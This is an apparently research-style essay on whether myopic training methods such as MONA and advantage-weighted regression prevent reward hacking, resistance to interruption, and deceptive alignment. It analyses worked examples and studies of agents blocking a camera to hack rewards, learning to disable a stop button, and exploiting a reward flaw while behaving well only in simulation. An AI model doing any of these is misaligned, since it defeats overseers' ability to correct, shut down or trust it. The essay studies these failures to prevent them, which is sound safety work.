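Heath tried replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned model. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour from the time, state and action, and another estimated the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two.

The best of these runs had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, enough for only about 31 full-length episodes, while Farquhar and colleagues' runs had about a million steps. Most of Heath's configurations also had only one run.

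Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. We therefore can't infer from the zero whether learned approval is safe. With more training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour, or it might learn to exploit errors in the classifiers.

Another limitation is that someone has to label which behaviour is a hack to train a classifier that predicts hacking. This is easy in Camera Dropbox, but MONA is supposed to help when an overseer can't recognise the hack. A model trained on people's forecasts of whether an action is useful would be a closer test of the proposal.

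### Camera-blocking with advantage weights

No published experiment appears to have tested these ideas with weighted regression. Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, policy gradients and PPO, and Heath used value iteration and PPO. The reasoning below is based on the formulas.

We can reduce Camera Dropbox to two choices. At the start, the agent can "score openly" for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or "block" the camera, which takes extra steps with a total penalty of 0.15. After blocking, it can push in one box for a reward of 1 or two boxes for a total of 2. Rewards are not discounted, and the recorded policy picked each option with equal probability at both choices.

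A critic fitted to the recorded returns gives "score openly" a value of 1. The average reward after blocking is 1.5, so "block" has a value of 1.35. The weight then passes this preference to the actor. We can compare this critic with one that assumes the best later action, and with two overseers. One overseer wants a single box in the hole and sees blocking only as a waste of time. The other considers blocking useless and scores it 0. The table shows the probability of blocking after one update, without a cap on the weights:

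| Source of the scores | Score openly | Block | Probability of "block", β = 1 | Probability of "block", β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic fitted to recorded returns | 1 | 1.35 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| Critic that assumes the best later action | 1 | 1.85 | 0.70 | 1.000 |
| Overseer who sees blocking as a delay | 1 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.047 |
| Overseer who sees blocking as useless | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.000 |

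The actor's loss is the same in every row. With either critic, the actor learns a two-step hack, even though no term in its loss connects blocking to the second box.

This can happen even if we freeze the critic before training the actor. The critic's score for "block" then doesn't depend on what happens next, so a diagram of that single decision looks just like the one for MONA. But the critic's parameters already contain what it learned from earlier episodes in which blocking led to higher reward. The theorem about control incentives doesn't cover this route, because its diagram treats the source of the scores as already fixed.

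Weighting whole episodes gives a similar result. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which uses offline reinforcement learning to control the software around language agents, shows more generally that behaviour more common in high-advantage episodes gains weight without any reward for individual actions. In the example with β = 1, episodes that contain "block" make up half the data but get 62% of the total weight.

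Weighted regression does limit hacks that are rare or missing in the data. If only 1% of the recorded first choices were "block", one update with β = 0.05 would raise its probability to about 0.92, or to 0.18 if the weights are capped at 20, as in AWR. If no recorded action blocked the camera, the ideal solution would give blocking zero probability.

Removing every episode that contains the complete hack may not prevent the actor from learning it. Suppose some recorded episodes block the camera and then push in one box, while others start with the camera already blocked and push in two. A critic trained on complete returns values "block" at 0.85. A critic that bootstraps from the best later action combines the two pieces, as in the stitching example, and values "block" at 1.85. The actor could then learn the hack even though no episode in the data contains all of it.

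A poor critic might fail to find such a hack for the same reason it fails to find good long-term plans. But this isn't a reliable safety measure, because improving the critic would remove it.

Training on the overseer's scores doesn't guarantee that the actor will avoid blocking the camera either. With β = 1, the actor still blocks it 46% of the time when the overseer treats blocking as only a delay, because weighted regression stays close to the recorded behaviour. The zero hacking rate under MONA came from PPO, which can directly lower the probability of an action and keeps collecting new data. A fair test would train AWR on the same recorded episodes, once with each kind of score, and compare how often the two actors block the camera.

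### The costs of relying on an overseer

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than agents with ordinary training, because MONA doesn't maximise the total. This can be an advantage when the reward is faulty, as in the programming experiment, but it is a loss when the reward is correct. For example, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that expert players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because no overseer would have known to approve it.

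MONA agents can still do better than their overseers, for instance by working faster or finding a plan that the overseer can recognise as good but wouldn't have thought of. But the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking in them. They proposed MONA for later systems whose hacks people might miss.

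MONA agents can still learn hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, some wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. In the end, the length penalty outweighed the reward gained this way, but MONA itself did not discourage it. Designers therefore need steps short enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too small to do serious harm. For very capable agents, such steps might have to be very short.

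As a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, the agent can optimise several steps of observed reward and then use approval in place of the remaining future, much as an n-step target uses a critic's value after n recorded rewards. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon usually improved performance but increased hacking. The agent could safely use a longer horizon when the hack required more boxes to block the camera. In practice, designers won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack needs. A longer horizon also doesn't always increase the total reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

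A short horizon can't rule out every multi-step hack. An agent might take the preparatory step for some other reason and then exploit the result. In Camera Dropbox, suppose the camera is already blocked, one box is in the hole and the other is beside it. Pushing in the second box gives an immediate reward of 1, which MONA counts in full. MONA stops the agent from blocking the camera in order to reach this state, but if the agent gets there anyway, only the overseer's disapproval can stop it from scoring again.

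This matters more for training on recorded data. If the recordings contain many states in which the camera is already blocked, the actor learns what to do in those states too, and the immediate reward favours the second box. An overseer would have to penalise that action explicitly.

The results depend on the quality of the overseer's approval. In Camera Dropbox, moderate noise did little harm if the horizon was suitable. With very noisy approval, the agent hacked more than it did with no approval, though without approval it needed a longer horizon to learn the task. Letting the agent explain its actions can help the overseer see their value, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

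A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post worried that an agent trained this way would learn actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that overseers can often correct their mistakes at the next step. If an overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, they can see the result and approve going back. The agent might be somewhat inefficient, but it would still book the table. This works when an error soon becomes visible, which is much less likely for an early decision in a long project.

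## How interruptions and newly collected data reach the critic

An overseer can also correct an agent while it is acting, by stopping it or replacing its action with a safer one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by going outside to carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task. Another agent might learn to disable the shutdown button.

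In advantage-weighted regression, the reward lost to an interruption affects earlier choices only through the regression weights, so whether the actor learns to avoid interruptions depends on how the critic handles the interrupted steps.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy rather than an event in the environment. When someone interrupts the agent, it follows a separate interruption policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as well as it would with no further interruptions.

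"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't stop it from learning the policy that would be optimal without them. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action in the next state, so forcing the agent to take a different action there doesn't change the target. But the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the probability of interruption can approach 1 only slowly, for example as 1 − c/log t after t steps.

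SARSA isn't safely interruptible, because its target uses the next action the agent actually executed. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the best policy is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if the overseer interrupts at least half the time. Avoiding the state where interruptions happen is worth 1.8, so SARSA learns to avoid it. SARSA becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, its target uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the one the agent was forced to take.

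### A stop button in the three-state example

Suppose the agent in the three-state example already tries to continue in s1 and s2, but a person forces it to quit in s1 half the time. The data record the executed action, so half the recorded actions in s1 are "quit". We add a third action in s0, "disable", which gives a reward of −1, switches off the button and leads to a copy of s1 where the agent always continues. "Disable" is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and "take" is still worth 2.

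A best-action critic values s1 at 9 and "invest" at 8.1, as if the button didn't exist. A SARSA critic averages the 9 from continuing with the 0 from quitting, so it values s1 at 4.5 and "invest" at 4.05. The last column shows the probability of "disable" after one weighted-regression update with β = 1, if the three actions in s0 were equally common in the data:

| Critic | V(s1) | Q(s0, invest) | Preferred action in s0 | Probability of "disable" |
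| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best recorded action | 9 | 8.1 | invest | 0.27 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | invest | 0.45 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | 6.3 | 5.67 | disable | 0.80 |
| SARSA | 4.5 | 4.05 | disable | 0.95 |

Only the critic changes from row to row, and "disable" keeps some probability even with the best-action critic.

The IQL rows are inferences from the formulas, since Orseau and Armstrong didn't test expectile critics. IQL should become less sensitive to interruptions as τ approaches 1, but the frequency of interruptions also matters. If the person interrupted nine times out of ten, IQL with τ = 0.9 would give "invest" a value of only 4.05, and "disable" would have a clearly higher value.

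AWR should behave more like SARSA, because recorded returns reflect the rewards lost to interruptions and AWR's value function averages over recorded behaviour. This is also an inference. AWR's exponential weight complicates the comparison because it favours actions with a wide spread of returns, and "invest" returns 8.1 when nobody interrupts. The probability of "disable" is 0.42 with plain returns, β = 1 and no cap, and 0.67 with AWR's usual β of 0.05 and its cap of 20.

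AWAC and CRR take the next action in the critic's target from the actor, which resembles Orseau and Armstrong's change to SARSA. With β = 1, the actor would almost always continue in s1, so "invest" would be worth about 8.1. With a large β, the actor would copy more of the forced "quit" actions, which would lower the value of "invest".

### The action in the backup and the action in the record

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent's response to overrides depends on which next action the critic uses in its target. The paper separates the "virtual" policy, which the agent chose, from the "empirical" policy, which includes the overrides. SARSA with virtual next actions converges to the same values as Q-learning, even though SARSA is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. An on-policy method learns about the policy it follows,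 while an off-policy method can learn about a different one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, had used this distinction to explain the difference between Q-learning and SARSA, but it doesn't predict how an agent responds to overrides.

In one experiment, an overseer might stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual SARSA learned to leave the switch alone. Empirical SARSA learned to disable it, as did an evolution strategy, which changes a policy's parameters and keeps the changes that raise total reward.

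However, a method that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself, for the same reason that it won't learn to circumvent an overseer. In another task, drinking whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank it, while the other two methods avoided it.

A further experiment made the overseer's decision depend on the agent's whole policy. The agent chose between a simulated and a real version of a task. In either version, exploiting a flaw in the reward paid 1 more than completing the task properly, and the real version paid 2 more than the simulated one. If the agent chose the real version, an overseer simulated its policy and, if it exploited the flaw in simulation, forced it to abort for a reward of −3. Each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its runs:

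| Method | Version chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Intended behaviour in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | real | exploit | exploit |
| Empirical SARSA | simulated | exploit | exploit |
| Evolution strategy | real | complete properly | exploit |

The overseer repeatedly caught the Q-learning agent, which at least made the faulty reward obvious. Empirical SARSA avoided the overseer, and the evolution strategy deceived it by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents earning less reward were preferable here.

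The result also depends on whether the data contain the intended action or the executed one. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it observed the intended action, because the randomness would then look like part of the environment. In the stop-button example, recording intended actions would have the opposite effect on safety. If the data list "continue" in s1 even when the person forced the agent to quit, half of these actions appear to end the episode with no reward, so "continue" is worth 4.5 and "invest" 4.05 under every critic in the table. Raising τ doesn't help, because IQL's Q-function averages over the possible next states. Anyone who trains on interrupted episodes should therefore record the executed action.

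Deleting the interrupted episodes isn't a reliable solution either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of learning from human interventions, helps explain why. The value of the agent's current action hardly distinguished the moments when people took over from those when they didn't. People instead took over after the value of the state had stopped rising or had fallen. Deleting the interrupted episodes would therefore remove many of the attempts that were going badly, and the critic would overestimate the value of the actions that led to them.

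### When an intervention is meant as feedback

People training robots often intervene so that the agent will learn from the correction. HIL-SERL, a robot-training system described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), stores human corrections with both the demonstrations and the data from the robot's own practice. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) trains its Q-network to give positive values to human actions and negative values to the robot actions that people interrupted, then uses TD learning to spread these values to other steps. *MILE* (2025) describes other methods that penalize interventions or give a negative reward in the states where they happen.

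By design, these methods do not keep the robot indifferent to interruption. Penalising interventions is useful if the robot can avoid them only by doing the task better. But if it can also hide from the person or disable the button, the critic will propagate the same penalty back to the step where it could have done so. A designer who wants the robot to learn from corrections without resisting them has to keep those options out of its reach or penalise them separately.

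Even an agent that doesn't resist interruptions may behave badly afterwards. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of past observations. A temporary override changed what entered this memory and increased the risk of collision once the policy regained control. The paper's best new network design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with a standard recurrent policy. Because the problem lies in the policy's memory, changing the critic's backup rule wouldn't necessarily solve it.

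An agent that accepts an interruption is not necessarily indifferent to it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a text version of the off-switch environment without training them on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, slightly above the estimated maximum of 40. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and after being shut down it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

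### A fixed record and a growing one

When the dataset is fixed, the actor cannot change the rewards and transitions the critic learns from. In AWAC and CRR, the actor's choices affect the critic's targets but add no new data. Unless the networks make errors, only strategies that are in the data, or that the critic can piece together from those strategies, can gain weight.

A fixed dataset also rules out the continued exploration that Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires. If the person interrupted every time the agent reached s1, the data would contain no example of the agent continuing from there. Even a best-action critic would then value "invest" at 0, and no new data would correct it.

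When training repeatedly collects new data, the actor's behaviour determines what the next critic learns. Suppose each round uses only data from the latest policy, with β = 1. With the SARSA critic, the probability of "disable" rises from one third to more than 0.99 in two rounds, while with the best-action critic it falls to less than 0.01 in five. With IQL and τ = 0.9, the probability is still 0.28 after five rounds because the values of "invest" and "disable" are so close. Once the agent nearly always disables the button, it collects little data on how often the person would still have interrupted, so a SARSA critic could keep an outdated, low value for "invest" even if the person had stopped interrupting.

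Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether controlling which new data enter training can prevent reward hacking. They first trained agents on data without hacks, then let them collect more data in environments where hacks were possible. In one task, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but a faulty cell gives a reward of +5 and the most rewarding strategy is to move the box down. Standard value-based agents learned hacks like this from the new data.

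MCVL checks a new transition if its reward differs enough from a learned reward model's prediction. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the transition and one without, and estimates the return of each using the current reward model and critic. If adding the transition lowers the estimate, MCVL discards it. Across seven tasks with ten runs each, MCVL prevented reward hacking and performed about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward.

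The timing of the check matters because the critic is also learning. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after each training step, they couldn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the policy changed, the critic had already begun to assign the hack a higher value. Looking several training steps ahead revealed the change while the current critic still rated it as worse.

This is good evidence that new data can introduce a hack into the critic, although the agents used Q-learning and a related actor-critic method rather than weighted regression. MCVL also needs a critic that already assigns a higher value to the intended behaviour. Without initial training on hack-free data, it did no better than the standard agent.

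### One-step learners under an outer loop

Information about later rewards can also enter through a second training process that selects among learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such selection makes learners with one-step objectives behave non-myopically. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean changes that a learner causes in its own future inputs, and they call an incentive to cause such changes hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there.

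In their reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, and Krueger and colleagues count it as a failure if the agent mostly cooperates. The agents learned by a simple policy gradient method with γ = 0.

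The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly changes the learning rates. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. The learners almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop, but they often did when populations were large and learners were replaced frequently, even though each learner's objective still covered only one step.

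This happened even when selection took place after every step and used only the latest reward. A policy that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a better current reward. Selection can therefore favour a policy for the effects of its past actions without adding up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that used a policy gradient on the total reward. It produced cooperation only when the total covered more than one step.

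A supervised learning test gave similar results. The learner predicted two random numbers with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both was best at each step. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Learners given ordinary training learned to predict zero, while those given population-based training often made a worse prediction on one step to make the next one easier.

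Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from each cooperative action. Cooperation then usually fell almost to the level seen without an outer loop, but it still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

Another experiment simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Population-based training with 20 learners improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and made the mix of users shift faster. Rotating the learners didn't prevent this. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows that selection can amplify such changes but doesn't show how large they are in real services.

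No one appears to have published a replication with weighted regression. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that a language model trained only to predict the next token might also sacrifice current performance to improve later predictions, but does not report this as a result.

### How this could happen in weighted regression

One of Krueger and colleagues' experiments had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with γ = 0, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This required an initial memory of mutual defection and a first state that followed cooperation. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

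The cause was a correlation between consecutive actions in the data. If they were independent, the estimated value of defecting would always be 0.5 higher than that of cooperating. But the agent tended to repeat its actions, so cooperating often followed cooperating, which made the average reward for cooperating look better. In the runs that failed the test, the estimated values of both actions stayed around −0.07.

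The same correlation could affect AWR, which stores data from many past policies. Suppose half the data come from a policy that cooperates 90% of the time and half from one that defects 90% of the time. Then 82% of "cooperate" actions follow a "cooperate" action, but only 18% of "defect" actions do. A critic with γ = 0 that can't see the previous action would learn average values of −0.18 for cooperating and −0.32 for defecting. An actor weighted by these averages with β = 0.05 would cooperate about 94% of the time.

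In this example, the critic attributes the benefit of an earlier action to the current one. Neither the critic nor the actor is looking ahead. If the critic's input included the previous action, defecting would have the higher value in both states. Using data from only the newest policy would also remove the correlation between the two actions if that policy chose each action independently.

Developers may also add an outer loop without intending to. If they train several actors and keep the one with the highest total reward, they select for everything that raises that total, regardless of what the actors' own loss contains. In the simplified camera-blocking task, an actor that blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes gets a reward of 1.85, while the intended behaviour gets 1. If developers train 100 actors on an overseer's approval and one learns this hack by accident, choosing the actor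 with the highest measured reward would select that actor.

Choosing once among finished actors by total reward is a weaker form of selection than population-based training, which copies successful parameters many times during a run. But it still selects for the total reward that the overseer's approval was meant to replace, so developers who train actors on approval should also use approval to choose among them.

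## What the trained actor may compute about the future

Developers can use a trained actor's total reward to measure how well it acts, but not to determine how it chooses its actions. Once we delete the critic, any foresight must come from the actor's own parameters. These could store responses that happen to work well in the long term, or they could compute a prediction of each action's consequences.

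### Two actors with the same loss

Suppose the agent in the three-state example sees a screen showing the reward for the last "continue", and that the screen showed 10 in every recorded episode. One actor stores "invest" for s0. Another multiplies the number on the screen by 0.81, compares the result with the 2 from "take" and chooses the action with the larger value. Both always choose "invest" in the recorded episodes. The loss depends only on the probabilities an actor gives to the recorded actions, so it is the same for both.

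The two actors act differently when the screen shows 1. The calculating actor computes a value of 0.81 for investing, so it takes the 2, while the other actor still invests.

More varied data would make it harder to tell whether an actor calculates the value of investing or follows a fixed rule. If the recorded episodes had shown many different amounts, an actor could learn to invest whenever the screen shows more than 2.47, without representing s1 or s2 at all. This rule leads to the same choices as the calculation as long as only the amount varies. If the screen also showed that the reward would come one step later, investing would be worthwhile only above 2.74, and an actor with the fixed rule would wrongly invest at 2.6.

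The kind of actor we get therefore depends on factors outside the loss, such as the network's design and the variety of the data. A network can easily store a response for every state when there are only three, but this is impossible in chess, where most positions after the opening are new. A chess network could still rely on rules of thumb, either alone or combined with some prediction.

Success at many different goals does require some knowledge of consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence. They assume that the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By offering the agent choices between two goals and recording which one it pursues, they can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at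 most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this is 0.1. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next step.

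The proof assumes an agent that never acts randomly and observes everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Removing the first matters here because weighted regression usually produces an actor that chooses randomly among several actions.

The theorem applies however the agent was trained, including with a per-sample loss. But Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. The theorem would also hold for a gigantic table with the right action for every goal and history, since we could work out the probabilities from the table. We have to look inside an actor to find out whether it predicts consequences when it acts.

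### Hubinger's case for myopic cognition

Evan Hubinger cares much more about whether a system thinks myopically than about whether its training is myopic, because he sees myopic cognition as a solution to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers didn't intend, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue this goal later. A model that cares only about its present output has nothing to gain from this strategy.

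Hubinger tentatively defines an agent as thinking myopically if its goal concerns only its output, not the output's effects on the world. Such an agent could still do well at long tasks by imitating a far-sighted process. For example, training a model to choose the same action as a Q-learning agent at every step could produce a model that predicts the Q-learning agent's action and copies it. It could also produce a model whose goal is the reward itself, and which picks the same actions because they lead to reward. If the Q-learning agent has an odd habit, the imitator will copy it, but the other model has no reason to.

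The two could also treat their own training differently. Hubinger worries that a model trying to reduce its loss over many episodes would give simpler answers now to make its later task easier, much like some of Krueger and colleagues' learners.

The loss in advantage-weighted regression trains the actor to match π*, the reweighted version of the recorded behaviour. With the coin-tossing critic and β = 1, π* invests with probability 0.506. An actor that pursued the highest return would almost always invest. If it did so with probability 0.99, its average loss against π* in s0 would be 2.28, compared with 0.69 for an exact imitator. So wherever π* differs from the best policy, the loss selects against an actor that openly pursues the return.

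Advantage-weighted regression can't select against an actor that pursues some other goal and matches π* during training to serve that goal, because that actor gives the same probabilities as one that only imitates π* and so has the same loss. This is the deceptive case that Hubinger wants to exclude.

### Why a step-by-step loss may not produce it

Shah summed up the disagreement by saying that he, Ngo and Demski also thought myopic cognition would be beneficial, but didn't expect myopic training to produce it. Shah thought this outcome was especially unlikely in generally intelligent systems.

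Ngo's reason was that a model has to reproduce some of the overseer's thinking to imitate the overseer. If the overseer is pursuing goal X, the model needs to reason about how to achieve X. Ngo asked which feature of myopic training would favour a model that thinks about X only to imitate the overseer over one that has adopted X as its own goal. Ngo also expected that training over a long horizon could produce myopic cognition, whatever that turns out to be, about as well as myopic training could. Hubinger found it quite plausible that long-horizon training could produce a myopic agent.

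Hubinger replied that in imitation, the overseer only produces its own best answer, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from it. Nobody judges whether the model's answer will have good results, so the model can't raise its score by making its results look good. This is a real difference from training on approval, but it concerns what training rewards. Shah didn't see why a model would be less likely to think ahead when a program rather than a person evaluates its output. He noted that by this standard, most deep reinforcement learning would count as myopic training.

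I think Ngo, Shah and Demski have the stronger argument. Hubinger describes a kind of reasoning that would be safer, but the loss alone gives little reason to expect it. In 2020 neither side could cite a trained network whose reasoning anyone had examined in this respect. Researchers have since looked inside several game-playing networks.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network's policy output suggests moves to a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy without the search. Their network had 109 million parameters and was trained by supervised learning on the search results of an earlier model. For each position, training moves the network's probability for each move towards that move's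 share of the search's visits. The loss therefore treats every position separately, as in weighted regression.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move. They wanted to know whether the network represents the third move when it chooses the first.

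The network has a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy of the position, then transferred the activations for one square at one layer from the second run to the first. If the network's answer gets much worse, it must have been using information stored there. Replacing the activations for the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, which naturally matter a lot.

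They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts one fact from the network's activations. It identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they used the same method on an untrained network.

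This is strong evidence that a loss with a separate term for each position can produce a network that looks ahead. But Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles because they are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. They also examined only one line of play per puzzle.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle, while probes could read the seventh only weakly. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it compares the two, but Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

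We also can't tell from these experiments whether the network is myopic in Hubinger's sense. It might represent the third move because it has a goal of winning. But imitating a far-sighted process also requires looking ahead, so the network might represent that move only because this helps it predict which move the search would choose.

### When look-ahead loses to habit

Sometimes the network finds the right move in an earlier layer but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output didn't. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working.

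The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, whereas 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. To test whether this caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

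When the researchers ran the original search on these positions, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training target wasn't the problem. The positions had probably never occurred in training, where playing safe is usually sensible.

The same network can store preferences and predict outcomes, and the two can conflict in an unfamiliar position. An actor's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to what it computes. An advantage-weighted actor that makes a short-sighted choice might have predicted the better outcome but not acted on it.

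### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner or model of the game. Its network has a memory and processes each observation three times before the agent acts. The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

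Using probes on the activations for each square, researchers could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

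To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to represent the long route. When they changed the last layer's activations, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

The agent also formed plans in types of levels it hadn't trained on, including some where walls appeared or disappeared during play. Stored responses are a harder way to explain this, although the evidence is a set of selected examples rather than a measured success rate. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

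In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. They identified 59 channels, each a grid of activations covering the whole board, that store planned movements. Other parts of the network extend a planned path one square at a time, stop it at walls and remove paths that lead nowhere. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

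The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers strengthened its path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. Stored responses to small boards would be unlikely to work on a level that large.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The activations in the path channels work somewhat like values, since the network keeps the path with the stronger activation. But they differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because they don't measure a path's length. The agent still tends to take short paths, because they usually connect a box to a target first.

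An actor can thus choose actions by a different standard from its training signal and still behave well. The mismatch is harmless here, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the agent has goals beyond the current level, which a deceptively aligned model would need. The evidence supports Ngo's doubt that training on individual actions prevents a system from reasoning about consequences, but it doesn't show that such training produces dangerous goals.

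### How similar the training is to advantage weighting

Leela's training is surprisingly close to advantage-weighted regression. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the search's visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

Σₐ y(a|s) Q(s, a) − λ KL(π‖y)

where π is the network's current policy, Q comes from the search and λ shrinks as the search gets longer. AWR's derivation maximises almost the same expression, but the policies in the divergence are the other way round and the old policy comes from the data. The two solutions are:

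| Method | Target probability of action a |
| --- | --- |
| AWR | μ(a∣s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s), with Z(s) rescaled because Q replaces the advantage |
| Leela's search, approximately | λ π(a∣s) / (α − Q(s, a)), where α makes the probabilities sum to 1 |

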